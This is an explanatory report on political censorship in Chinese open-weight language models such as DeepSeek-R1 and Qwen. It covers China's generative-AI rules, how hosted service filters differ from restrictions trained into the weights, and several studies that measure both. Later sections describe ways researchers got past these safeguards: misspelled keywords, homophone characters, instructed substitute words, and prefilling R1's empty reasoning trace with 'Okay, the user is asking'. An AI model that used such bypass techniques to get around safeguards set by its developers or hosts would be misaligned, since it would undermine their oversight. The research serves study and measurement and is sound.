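# Political censorship in Chinese open-weight AI models and efforts to remove it

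## Open weights and what a developer can still control

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the large language model DeepSeek-R1 as a free download on 20 January 2025. Anyone with enough hardware can run R1 offline, with no connection to DeepSeek, but the copy still keeps to the Chinese government's position on certain subjects. Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, asked a locally deployed copy about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement. The reply contained almost no history. It began by calling Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and ended with confidence in "complete reunification" under the Communist Party. In Global Voices' *‘Let’s talk about something else’* (2025), DeepSeek's own online chatbot began its answer with the same words when asked whether Taiwan is a country.

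Many other models from Chinese developers also refuse political questions or answer them with the state's account. DeepSeek can filter a model's answers on its own website but not on someone else's machine, so the passage about Taiwan must have come from the weights that DeepSeek published. R1 is therefore a useful case for studying how much control a developer keeps over a model after releasing it, and how much control a government keeps through the developer.

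### What is in the download

The download consists mostly of the model's weights, a very long list of numbers that determine what the model puts out for a given input. R1 has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them to produce each token (a word or a piece of a word). *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford University policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), calls a model "open-weight" if people are free to download, use and modify its weights. Many people expect "open source" to also cover the training data and training code, which few developers release. An outsider can run R1 and inspect its weights, but cannot look up the training examples that led it to write about Taiwan as it does.

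Weights get their values from training, which has two stages. In pre-training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model and adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token really comes next. If *w* stands for the weights and *x*₁, *x*₂, … for the tokens of the text, training pushes down the sum of

−log *p*_w(*x*_t | *x*₁, …, *x*_{t−1})

over every position *t*. The expression is large wherever the model gave the true next token a low probability, so pushing the sum down amounts to making the model a better guesser. The text for DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which R1 descends, came to 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English, as Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, report. A model at this point is a base model. It has picked up a great deal about the world and about language, but all it does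 is continue text. Given a question, it might answer, or it might add four more questions, as if the page were an exam.

Post-training turns the base model into something that behaves like an assistant. The two main methods are supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the model to imitate examples of good responses to prompts, and reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a scoring system grades them, and the weights are adjusted to make high-scoring responses more likely. R1 went through rounds of both. For one of the scoring systems, DeepSeek collected 106,000 prompts with responses labeled "safe" or "unsafe" according to the company's guidelines. A developer could use the same method to make a model avoid a political subject, because whoever writes the guidelines decides what the model learns to avoid.

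Post-training changes the same weights that hold a model's knowledge and skills, so the new habits and avoidances are mixed in with everything else. The R1 download therefore has no separate censorship file that someone could delete. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) lists the idea of a neutral core with an added filter as one of the six.

R1 is also a reasoning model, so post-training taught it to write out its working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. The trace appears between two markers ahead of the final reply. In the Taiwan case, there was nothing between the markers, and the official text followed. For Sherwood News' *A free, powerful Chinese AI model just dropped*, a reporter asked the version on DeepSeek's website about the treatment of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in China's Xinjiang region. That trace included the line "my guidelines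 require me to present China's official stance." The line may not reflect actual instructions, because the same weights generate both the trace and the reply, and a model can write about guidelines that nobody ever gave it in that form.

The model could also have been given literal instructions in a system prompt, a block of text that whoever runs the model places before the user's message, usually out of the user's sight. A bank might write, "You are the bank's support assistant. Discuss only banking." The system prompt doesn't change the weights. The model processes it along with the user's question, so its behaviour changes as soon as the bank rewrites the prompt. DeepSeek decides what the system prompt says on its own website, but on a downloaded copy that decision belongs to the host, meaning whoever runs the copy, whether a cloud company or a person with a laptop.

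### The usual ranking

Companies that sell access to a model normally divide authority over it into layers. The developer sets the outer limits, a company that builds a product on the model gives instructions within those limits, and the product's users work within both. For example, if a bank restricts its assistant to banking, a customer can ask for shorter answers but can't get it to write a film script, and the bank can't switch off the developer's rule against helping with weapons.

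OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets some rules that neither companies nor users can change, and a larger set of defaults that they can. (OpenAI uses "developer" for the company building the product, but here it means the one who trained the model.) OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives an example of each. A hard rule forbids helping a user make a bomb, but a user who asks to be mocked is only overriding a default against abuse, so the model should generally go along. OpenAI wants its models to follow this order even when some people would dislike the result. The alternative it considers is to train models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, which would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale.

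A developer could make a political restriction either a default or a hard rule. If it were a default, the model would drop it once a user asked for a different account. OpenAI treats objectivity about facts as a default, and a user has to ask explicitly for anything else. A hard rule would apply whatever the user or the host wanted.

The order of priority among instructions holds partly because the model has been trained to give some instructions more weight than others. It also depends heavily on the developer running the model on its own computers and controlling everyone else's access. OpenAI states that its document describes the model and leaves out much of the product, which also includes monitoring, enforcement of usage policies and other layers. Publishing the weights lets others run the model without going through the developer.

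### What publication takes away

When a developer releases a model's weights, the most visible control it loses is the service filter, separate software around a hosted model that blocks or deletes text. DeepSeek's filter compares each user query with a list of keywords. If something matches, the conversation goes to another DeepSeek model for review, and the system may then retract the answer. In *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, Meyer (2025) describes what appears to be this filter at work. The app begins typing about the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, then wipes the text and suggests another topic. The weights include none of this software. Guo and colleagues recommend that companies offering R1 as a service build a similar system, and add that they can customise the standards it applies. DeepSeek can therefore enforce filtering on its own site but only recommend it to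 other hosts, and a host in Toronto, for example, can ignore the recommendation without losing anything.

Developers also lose the ability to monitor how people use a model once others can run it themselves. Conversations in DeepSeek's app pass through the company's hands and may be sent to China, but when people run the model themselves, their conversations stay where the model is running. DeepSeek doesn't know how many such copies exist. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that nobody knows everywhere open models end up, and that researchers have to rely on download counts and similar traces.

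A developer can't notice misuse without monitoring or punish it without user accounts. OpenAI has banned people for asking ChatGPT how its models work, according to Meyer. To cut off someone who had downloaded R1, DeepSeek would have to delete the model from that person's computer.

Developers who release a model's weights also lose control over updates, which is less noticeable but perhaps as serious. The developer of a hosted model can change it for every user at once, whether or not they want the change. DeepSeek later released a revised R1, called R1-0528, but a host who prefers the January version can keep it indefinitely, with whatever faults or freedoms it has. This limits governments too. If the official position on an event shifts, or a new subject becomes sensitive, the old copies will still reflect their original training.

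A restrictive licence might have given DeepSeek some legal control over R1. Its licence for V3, the December 2024 model that shares a base with R1, restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. But DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT License, which lets people use, change and redistribute the model with few conditions. It therefore gave up most of its legal control over R1 as well as its technical control.

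The developer can then control the model only through training done before release. Every copy includes the changes that training made to the weights, and a limit on answers built into the weights is a trained restriction. It needs no server and no cooperation from the host, who may not know about it. But hosts can fine-tune the released model, meaning that they can train it further on a smaller set of examples they choose, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this could compromise the protections built into a public model.

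How much influence a developer keeps by setting a model's restrictions first depends a lot on how much effort it takes others to change them. Copying R1 costs almost nothing, but Naseh and colleagues say academic researchers can't afford the computing power to retrain it. Most people would struggle even to run the full model, which doesn't fit on a consumer laptop. For that reason, DeepSeek also released small models made by distillation, which meant training other developers' models on R1's outputs. A host who only mildly objects to the restriction may well leave it in place.

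### From the state to the user

OpenAI describes a ranking with the developer at the top. In the Chinese case, the government belongs above the developer. Every developer answers to some government, and OpenAI's hard rules are partly meant to keep its models from breaking the law, but a Chinese company that wants people in China to be able to use its model legally must also account for rules on political content. Meinhardt and colleagues expect those rules to shape the company's work from collecting text to fine-tuning.

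The state can give DeepSeek orders and punish it for ignoring them, and DeepSeek can shape the model's weights through training. A host then gets the weights as a file from Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, and this gives DeepSeek no authority over the host. The state's demands can therefore reach the host only as behavior trained into the model. The host decides what the user sees. It writes the system prompt, chooses whether to add filters, and may or may not mention that the assistant on its website is R1. When someone runs a copy on their own laptop, the host and the user are the same person.

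Chinese political censorship is a useful case for testing how well that works, partly because the restriction is easy to recognise. Nearly all developers train their models to refuse to give instructions for making explosives, so such a refusal is little evidence of who wanted it. Naseh and colleagues call these shared limits "global censorship" and use "local censorship" for what one model withholds but comparable models from elsewhere do not. A question about Tiananmen Square distinguishes the two immediately. A full answer is also harmless and can be checked against a history book, whereas testing whether explosives training has worn off requires handling dangerous text.

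Many hosts outside China would prefer not to have the restriction, since a model that avoids whole subjects is less useful for some of their purposes, as the education company DeepLearning.AI observes in *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. But Meinhardt and colleagues find that possible censorship doesn't deter many adopters, especially businesses, and a firm that uses R1 to sort invoices may never run into it. Perplexity, an American company that runs an AI search engine, fine-tuned R1 on about 300 censored topics and published the result as R1 1776, and others have made their own attempts. Because some of the people who hold the weights want the restriction gone, it is a better test of a developer's lasting control than a limit nobody minded would be.

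### Refusal, official line, omission

Political restrictions show up in answers in different forms, and it helps to keep them apart. Suppose a user asks what happened in Tiananmen Square in June 1989, when troops killed hundreds of pro-democracy protesters. (The three replies that follow are invented.)

When a model refuses a question about 1989 with "I'm sorry, I can't discuss that," the user learns nothing about the subject but can tell that the model is withholding information.

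An official-line answer gives the Chinese state's account as the model's own: "In 1989 the government took firm and correct measures against a political disturbance, and the stability that followed made the country's growth possible." The user gets a fluent reply with no sign that anyone disputes this account. An answer that attributes the claim, such as "The Chinese government maintains that its measures were correct," reports the official line without adopting it, and could then describe what other people say.

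An answer can omit the central fact even when everything it says is true: "In the spring of 1989, students gathered in the square to mourn Hu Yaobang, a former party leader, and to call for reform. The square is now among the most visited sights in Beijing." Only a reader who already knows about the shootings will notice that they are missing. Omission is also the hardest form of censorship to attribute to anyone, since a small model may leave out a fact because it never learned it.

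Naseh and colleagues class answers as censored if they are template-like praise of China or outright refusals, so a count based on their definition would miss the invented answers about the student gathering and the sightseeing. Actual answers can be even harder to classify. The reporter from Sherwood News also ran a downloaded version of R1 on a laptop and asked it about the Uyghurs. It described the re-education camps as a "controversial vocational education and training program" and mentioned global concerns about human rights only in passing. That answer combines the official line with omission, but it isn't a refusal.

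## What Chinese rules require and whether they reach released weights

China regulates chatbots mainly through one short regulation, the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued it with six other central government bodies, and it took effect on 15 August 2023.

Article 4 requires AI services to uphold the "Core Socialist Values," the Communist Party's official list of values for the country and its citizens. It forbids content that incites people to subvert the state or overthrow the socialist system, endangers national security, harms the nation's image, encourages separatism or undermines national unity. It also forbids promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity, along with "fake and harmful information." The article doesn't mention Tiananmen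 Square, Taiwan or any other specific subject, so companies have to work out which questions they could break the rules by answering.

These duties fall mainly on the "provider," which Article 22 defines as anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service, through a chat window or a programming interface. The provider is responsible for the model's text as if it had written the text itself. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, correct the problem and report it to the authorities. Article 14 lists further training of the model as an example of a correction, so corrections can include changes to the weights as well as filtering.

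Article 2 limits these requirements to services offered to the public in mainland China. A Shanghai hospital that uses a model only to summarise its own records is exempt, as is a university that develops a model without offering it to the mainland public. A host in Toronto with only Canadian customers is also exempt. If it began serving people in mainland China, Article 20 would let the CAC call for "technical measures" against it, which presumably means blocking.

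### The government's case

The stated purpose of the Interim Measures is to promote the healthy development of generative AI while protecting national security, the public interest and people's rights. Article 3 commits the state to "placing equal emphasis on development and security." *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) traces this idea to a 2014 statement by Xi Jinping, China's leader, that development is the foundation of security and security a precondition of development. In this view, political control is one of the conditions for technical progress.

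The regulation makes some concessions to development. It provides for "tolerant and cautious" supervision and encourages international exchange. An April 2023 draft would have required providers to apply for a security assessment before offering any generative AI service to the public, but the final version requires one only for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people (Library of Congress, 2023).

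Chinese uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. The technical standards that support the regulation list 31 *anquan* risks. Most of them, including discrimination, defamation and leaks of personal information, would fit in an American company's safety policy. The most contentious are a few political ones, such as harming the national image. A true statement can harm a country's image, so a rule against such harm can require a model to withhold it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated *Cybersecurity Technology—Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training*, a draft standard on training data. According to the translators' note, the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Party rule.

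### How a company tests its model

The regulation doesn't explain how to measure any of this. A national standards committee for cybersecurity supplied the method in February 2024 with a document numbered TC260-003, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Its successor, GB/T 45654-2025, is the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, which develops the Qwen models, were among the organisations that drafted it. The main thresholds are the same in both documents:

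| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |
| Training data, checked by hand | None | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
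| Training data, checked by software | None | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |

The company writes its own questions and should update them at least monthly. The bank of questions the model should refuse needs at least 20 for each of 17 risks, including subversion, separatism and harm to the national image. The bank of questions it should answer must cover China's system, image, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs," among other subjects. The model can refuse no more than 15 out of 300 of these, so one that refused everything about China would fail.

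These tests may help explain why models give answers that follow the official line. A model has to answer many questions about China, and an answer fails the first test if it harms the national image. A fluent answer that follows the government's account meets both requirements. Neither standard calls for answers like R1's passage on Taiwan, although TC260 did ask companies to guide models toward "positive" content.

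For the first test, both standards define "model-generated content" as the model's direct output, before any other processing. This matters for open weights because a company can't raise its score with a service filter. The model itself must produce acceptable text at least 90 percent of the time, and the 2025 standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples as one way to achieve this.

Companies must also check each source of training data, such as a website, before and after collecting from it. They can't use a source if more than 5 percent of its content is "illegal and unhealthy." TC260 banned training on any information blocked under Chinese internet rules. Read literally, the ban could exclude many foreign news sites, but the requirements in the 2025 standard leave it out.

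It is hard to tell how strictly officials enforce these rules. The translators of the 2025 standard doubt that the government can enforce its more demanding parts, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they release models.

### Registration

Under Article 17, a service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the CAC. TC260 explains what the company must submit. The company can do the assessment itself or hire someone else, and must mark each requirement as met, unmet or not applicable, with evidence. If it does the assessment itself, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and legality must sign the report, so the authorities can hold them responsible.

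Registration can also matter to companies that don't train their own models. Under the 2024 document, providers building on someone else's foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt) had to use one already filed with the authorities. A Shenzhen start-up offering a public chatbot based on downloaded weights would therefore have needed a registered model. This gave developers a reason to make the models they released acceptable to Chinese regulators, since many potential hosts were in China. The 2025 standard's requirements don't repeat the rule, but the Interim Measures still require providers to use foundation models from lawful sources.

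### Why the released weights carry the restrictions

The Interim Measures and the two standards regulate services and have no requirements specific to publishing weights. Weights on Hugging Face don't produce answers until someone runs them. Article 22 covers services provided through "other means", which arguably includes publication, but the regulation's other requirements are hard to apply to published weights. A developer can't sign agreements with users it doesn't know about or stop a model from generating illegal text on someone else's computer.

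For models that run on a user's own device, the 2025 standard requires activation through official channels, an on-device keyword filter, safety logs and regular updates when the device is online. A plain download of R1 has none of these features. It seems more likely that such downloads fall outside the standard than that officials have tolerated very public violations of it. Either way, the rules don't directly explain why a downloaded copy gives the official position on Taiwan.

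The simplest explanation is that developers train one model for both public use in China and open release. DeepSeek offers its models to the public in China, so those models have to pass the tests, and the 90 percent test applies to output before filtering. If the company then publishes the same weights, they carry the same restrictions, even though no rule required it. The 2024 document already contained this test when DeepSeek released R1. A local copy of R1 and DeepSeek's own chatbot also gave matching replies about Taiwan, which fits this explanation. A second, unrestricted version would cost money to train and test, and might embarrass the company at home.

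DeepSeek's more recent policy also suggests that its hosted services and open releases can share a model. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that the company now approves the two separately, and that a model approved for hosting doesn't automatically qualify for open release. That rule makes sense only if the same model can be a candidate for both.

Filtered training data is another possible explanation. The standards require filtering, but it explains gaps in a model's knowledge better than it explains refusals, the behaviour people notice most. A model that had never read about the 1989 killings would have no reason to refuse questions about them. The thresholds also allow a lot of forbidden text. They apply to items rather than tokens, but for a sense of scale, 4 percent of the 14.8 trillion tokens used to train R1's base model would be almost 600 billion.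 Filtering probably contributes to some omissions, but it can't be the whole explanation.

Developers might also restrict their releases out of caution. Article 4 is vague, the CAC can have a service suspended, and police can act against executives living in China whether or not the law covers releases on Hugging Face. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is circumstantial. It is also hard to separate from the first, because a cautious developer and one that simply releases its domestic model would usually publish the same weights. A better test would be a model that a Chinese company published but never intended to offer in China. If that model had the same restrictions and hadn't inherited them from an earlier one, caution would look more important.

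Of the three, the shared model has the strongest evidence, though filtering and caution may add to its effects. If so, the Chinese government has influenced what people read in Toronto without writing a rule for them. That influence also depends on a single version being more convenient for developers. If separate versions for home and abroad became easy to maintain, the Interim Measures would not stop a company from publishing the less restricted one.

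### Whether Beijing will restrict open releases

The government could also stop Chinese companies from publishing weights. Xi told a Shanghai conference in July 2026 that countries should "encourage open source and openness." Some observers took this as a firm commitment to open models, but Webster points out that the same speech called for AI to remain secure and controllable. He concludes that Beijing wants both and hasn't decided how to balance them. The government didn't stop several powerful releases, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3, so he infers that officials didn't consider them an unacceptable risk.

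Officials also have reasons to like open releases. These releases get Chinese technology into businesses around the world, may bring customers to Chinese cloud services, and put pressure on the prices of American competitors trying to recover the cost of much more expensive models.

Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this. Someone in China could run an unrestricted model privately, but the most capable ones may need millions of dollars of hardware, and spreading the output would mean using platforms that verify identities and monitor posts. He also mentions the political restrictions built into released weights but gives more attention to surveillance. His argument is persuasive about mass mobilisation. It also suggests that trained restrictions matter less to the Party's domestic security than one might expect, since the state has other ways to control what people share.

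He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests could plausibly change the government's mind. Mark Witzke, a technology policy researcher at the University of California San Diego, told Shen (2026) of the South China Morning Post that China may decide open models are too dangerous to release if their abilities approach those of the most dangerous closed models. He cited biological as well as cyber risks.

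On 16 October 2026, two months after Webster's analysis, the commerce and science ministries proposed rules that would affect publication. Their draft would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned or restricted exports. Companies must already register before exporting any technology in the draft. The Ministry of Commerce's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), a set of answers to journalists, says that open-source releases would qualify for automatic licences, issued almost as soon as a company applies, and that technology already in the public domain would be exempt. The ministry says this approach supports open development while protecting against misuse and loss of control.

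The ministry's examples of dangerous technology include AI that generates malicious code and AI that helps find software vulnerabilities. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times, also lists the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. None of these examples concerns a model's political answers.

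Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) reports that the developers DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed open releases within a week. A general ban therefore looks unlikely for now. But The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is making clear it could cut off the supply of open models, and officials could use the registration system to delay or refuse a future release.

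## Service filters and trained restrictions: the evidence from DeepSeek-R1

A Chinese company's model has to pass the 90 percent test without a filter, but the company can add one afterwards, and the big chatbot services do. When DeepSeek's website doesn't answer a question about Tiananmen Square, the cause may be the service filter, a trained restriction or both. Only the trained restriction would remain in a downloaded copy.

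### Telling the two apart

Users can sometimes tell a service filter from a trained restriction by watching the screen. In *Controlling information in the age of AI*, the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders describes asking DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, then began to type "Liu," for the dissident Liu Xiaobo, and the whole text vanished. A language model produces one token at a time and can't delete what it has already sent. Deleting the list takes separate software, so a disappearing answer is a reliable sign of a service filter.

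A refusal that stays on the screen is harder to interpret, because it could come from the model or from a filter that replaced the model's answer. The best test is to run the published weights on a separate machine, with no system prompt, and ask the same question again. If the model still refuses, the refusal comes from the weights.

Using a copy hosted by another company is less reliable, because moving a model from a Chinese company's servers to an American cloud can replace one filter with another. SpeechMap, a project that tests which requests models won't answer, found that Microsoft's Azure cloud has its own moderation layer, which customers can't fully switch off. That layer blocked nearly 60 percent of SpeechMap's prompts, according to Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (2025).

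In early 2024, Nancy Yu compared chatbots on Chinese platforms with their counterparts on Hugging Face for the newsletter ChinaTalk, asking them political questions. When asked whether governments should punish people for mocking national leaders, Alibaba's model on Hugging Face defended such mockery as part of a fundamental human right. On a Chinese platform, it said the answer depended on the type of government. A different version of the model or a hidden system prompt seems a more likely explanation than keyword filters, which Yu suggests as a possible cause, because a filter that deletes text can't write a different answer. DeepSeek's model at the time gave pro-Party answers in both places, which suggests that they came from training.

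### The filters on five services

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (2026), Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied the filters without access to the companies' servers. With three experts on Chinese information controls, they compiled 80 potentially sensitive questions, each in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. In March 2025 a program typed all 240 versions into five chatbots, five times each, while the researchers decrypted the traffic reaching their own browser. This let them compare what the server sent with what the screen displayed. In DeepSeek's traffic, a normal answer usually ended with the label "stop" and a blocked one with "content_filter."

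All five services block content with an input filter, which checks the question before the model answers, and an output filter, which checks the answer as the model produces it. The chatbots can also search the web before answering, and Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek and Kimi sometimes block a conversation after the search results come back. By then the links have reached the user's computer, although the user doesn't see them.

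Output filters leak answers as well as links. When the researchers asked Qwen who leads China, the server sent an answer that named Xi Jinping and described his position, but the screen showed only a warning that the output might contain inappropriate content.

This is how many questions each service blocked at least once in five attempts:

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) |
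|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 |
| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 |

The table covers only the filters. Doubao, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, blocked very little, but a filter has little to block if the model already avoids the subject.

The input filters on DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions on all five attempts. Output filters were much less consistent. Counting each service separately, they removed an answer at least once for 349 questions, but did so every time for only 29 of them. The question is the same on each attempt, but the model words its answer differently and may or may not use a name that triggers the filter.

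Searching the web also seemed to make DeepSeek more likely to block its answers. Among questions that passed the input filter, 88 percent received unblocked answers when DeepSeek skipped the search, compared with only 22 percent when it completed one. Foreign web pages may introduce names and phrases that trigger blocking. DeepSeek blocked 28 of the 33 answers for which it had retrieved material from Wikipedia. But it searched the web for only a minority of questions, and those may have been more sensitive to begin with.

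Ablove and colleagues eventually got past the input and output filters for every question those filters had blocked. They misspelled sensitive English words, replaced Chinese characters with others that sound the same, and told the models to use substitute words in their replies. The models then gave relevant answers, so in these cases the filters had blocked topics the models could discuss. A person running the same models without the filters wouldn't have needed the tricks.

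In 36 cases in the traffic, DeepSeek's server sent a refusal as a complete, normally finished answer, with no filter involved. Each refusal began "I am sorry, I cannot answer that question" and continued with the same sentence about being a helpful and harmless assistant. Naseh and colleagues got exactly the same text from an offline copy of R1 when they asked it to discuss the historical significance of Tiananmen Square. The hosted model was V3 rather than R1, but the two share a base, and the matching text is good evidence that this refusal comes from training.

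These trained refusals were unreliable, appearing in about three of five attempts at the same question. Official-line answers were also unreliable. One of Qwen's five answers about the removal of Qin Gang, China's former foreign minister, called it a "normal cadre rotation exchange," but the other four cited his dismissal and reports of an affair. Ablove and colleagues think companies need filters because training alone is too inconsistent to satisfy the law. That fits the national standard, which lets a model fail up to 10 percent of the time before any filtering.

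The filters affect people outside China too. In February 2025 the researchers also tested the services from Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The input filters of DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao blocked the same questions in all three places.

### Ten thousand prompts for an offline R1

Naseh and colleagues studied the restrictions that remain after R1 is downloaded. They wanted to separate R1's "local" censorship from the "global" censorship it shares with reference models such as OpenAI's o1, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama. "Local" here means specific to R1, not run on a local computer. Comparing the models can show that R1 is unusual on some subject, but not whether a regulator, a cautious manager or an accident of training made it so.

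Naseh and colleagues gave OpenAI's o3-mini-high an older set of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics, almost certainly the one published in Ian Webster's *1,156 Questions Censored by DeepSeek* while R1 was at the top of the US App Store. The model declined about 83 percent of them. Many were harmful requests that happened to have a Chinese subject, so a high refusal rate on this set would be weak evidence of political censorship.

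To build a better set of questions, the researchers began with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but were archived by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. From these they defined 96 categories of sensitive subjects, including people and events. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them. The researchers also searched two collections of about 85 million posts each, from Twitter and Reddit, for clear English questions on the same subjects.

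They then removed harmful requests by discarding any prompt that at least one of three models (o3-mini-high, GPT-4o and Llama-3-8B-Instruct) flagged as unsafe. This strict rule probably removed some legitimate political questions too. Finally, they gave the remaining prompts to R1 and kept only the ones it censored, about 10,030 in total, nine-tenths of them from Twitter and Reddit.

In response to these prompts, R1 gave template-like praise of China or its government in 97.3 percent of cases, like the passage on Taiwan, and refused in the other 2.7 percent. Counting only refusals would therefore have missed nearly all of the censorship. Both kinds of answer came with an empty reasoning trace, but this is partly a matter of definition, because Naseh and colleagues included the empty trace in their description of each kind. An answer in which R1 reasoned at length before arriving at the government's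 position would have fitted neither description.

### How often R1 censors

R1 censored 100 percent of the English prompts in the final set because the researchers had removed every prompt that R1 answered. The set therefore can't show how often R1 censors questions about China, but it is useful for studying what the censorship looks like and for testing ways around it.

GPT-4o wrote 1,164 of the original questions, and about 1,030 of them remain in the final set, making up 10.3 percent of it. By this rough estimate, R1 must have censored nearly nine in ten of the 1,164. The true rate among harmless questions may be higher, because the safety check probably removed some of the missing ones before R1 received them. Estimating the rate for the Twitter and Reddit questions would require knowing how many R1 answered.

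Naseh and colleagues also ran a balanced test that avoids the problem. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, or 2,880 questions, and this time the researchers counted every answer. R1 censored more than 90 percent of the questions in 86 categories, including 66 in which it censored all 30. The lowest rate, 67 percent, was for the Great Leap Forward, the economic campaign of 1958 to 1962 that led to a catastrophic famine. The rate for questions about the Dalai Lama was 77 percent.

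This is the study's strongest evidence that R1's restriction is both real and broad. The evidence covers only a certain kind of question, though, because the categories came from censored material and the researchers told GPT-4.1 to write as an interviewer researching sensitive political topics. R1 would presumably respond very differently to questions about Chinese cooking or train timetables.

The type of task also matters. Naseh and colleagues translated the 1,965 censored articles into English, then asked R1 to summarise or translate them, along with 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. They saw no censorship, although the texts contained much that a keyword filter would have blocked. The trained restriction seems to respond to direct questions, so a newspaper could use R1 to translate an article about Tiananmen Square and never learn that it won't answer a question about the same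 events.

The researchers got around the restriction by filling in the start of the empty trace. R1 often begins its reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking," so they added that phrase to the prompt after the marker that opens the trace, repeating it if necessary. R1 then reasoned and fully answered 97.86 percent of the prompts. In 202 of the remaining cases it reasoned but still refused, and in 13 it refused without reasoning. This method changes how the model starts its response, unlike misspelling "Tiananmen," which gets past software that checks words. The result also shows that R1 can produce much fuller answers on these subjects than it usually does.

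### Other languages and other models

GPT-4o translated all 10,030 prompts into three languages. R1 censored 99.57 percent in Chinese, 81.34 percent in Korean and 61.16 percent in Farsi. The English rate isn't comparable, because it was fixed at 100 percent by selecting only prompts that R1 censored in English. The other three rates are easier to compare with each other, since the prompts weren't selected for how R1 handled them in those languages. The near-total Chinese rate also suggests that the English result wasn't due to random variation. If R1's behaviour changed much between attempts, it would have censored far fewer of the Chinese versions.

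Naseh and colleagues suggest that the differences may reflect how much attention DeepSeek gave each language when it trained the restriction. That would explain why Farsi has the lowest rate, but translation could also have made some questions vaguer or less recognisable.

DeepSeek-V3 gave censored responses to 13.4 percent of the English prompts: 1,296 template answers and 48 refusals, mostly about the Tiananmen killings. V3 ran on Azure, so Microsoft's moderation layer might have affected the refusals. That layer is unlikely to have produced the template answers, because an American company has no reason to build a filter that praises the Chinese government.

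The gap between 13.4 and 100 percent exaggerates the difference between the models. The researchers chose the prompts because R1 censored them, so the set leaves out any question that V3 would censor and R1 would answer. SpeechMap, which didn't choose its questions based on R1's answers, also found R1 more restricted than V3, but by a much smaller margin. It asked both models 50 questions on sensitive Chinese subjects and used another AI model to label each answer complete, evasive or a denial. In Chinese, V3 gave complete answers 52 percent of the time and R1 30 percent (China Media Project, 2025).

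The choice of model can also make trained censorship seem to disappear. The small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 censored no more than 0.3 percent of the 10,030 prompts. Someone who ran one on a laptop, thinking it was R1, could easily conclude that all the censorship happened on DeepSeek's servers.

Most of the censorship of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba's Qwen team, apparently does happen on its official website. Naseh and colleagues found only 13 clear refusals when they ran the model themselves on the same prompts, but the website was much stricter. They don't know how its extra layer works. In one of the 13 refusals, the model's reasoning described the protests, the arrival of the army and the deaths of many people, then concluded that it couldn't discuss politically sensitive topics. The answer told the user to consult reliable sources. The count covers only clear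 refusals, so it may miss answers in which the model's reasoning led to the official line.

Alibaba released Qwen3, its next generation of models, in April 2025. In results SpeechMap published on 1 May, Qwen3 gave complete answers to about 60 percent of the English questions, and it evaded or refused less than R1 in every language tested. Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, reviewed Qwen3's English answers and found that it refused anything that mocked Xi or mentioned Tiananmen. On Hong Kong and Chinese democracy, it explained the merits of government policy after reasoning that it needed to clear up "misunderstandings." A service filter could have produced the refusals, but the reasoning must have come from the model, whether or not a host prompted it.

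As with R1, Qwen3's answers depended on the form of the request. It took the Party's side in essays but would write a full speech condemning China's treatment of Tibetan culture. Colville also thinks some answers that SpeechMap counted as complete avoided the point. One satirical essay about China's surveillance cameras made fun of many things but left out the loss of privacy. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably a little too high.

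### An earlier case

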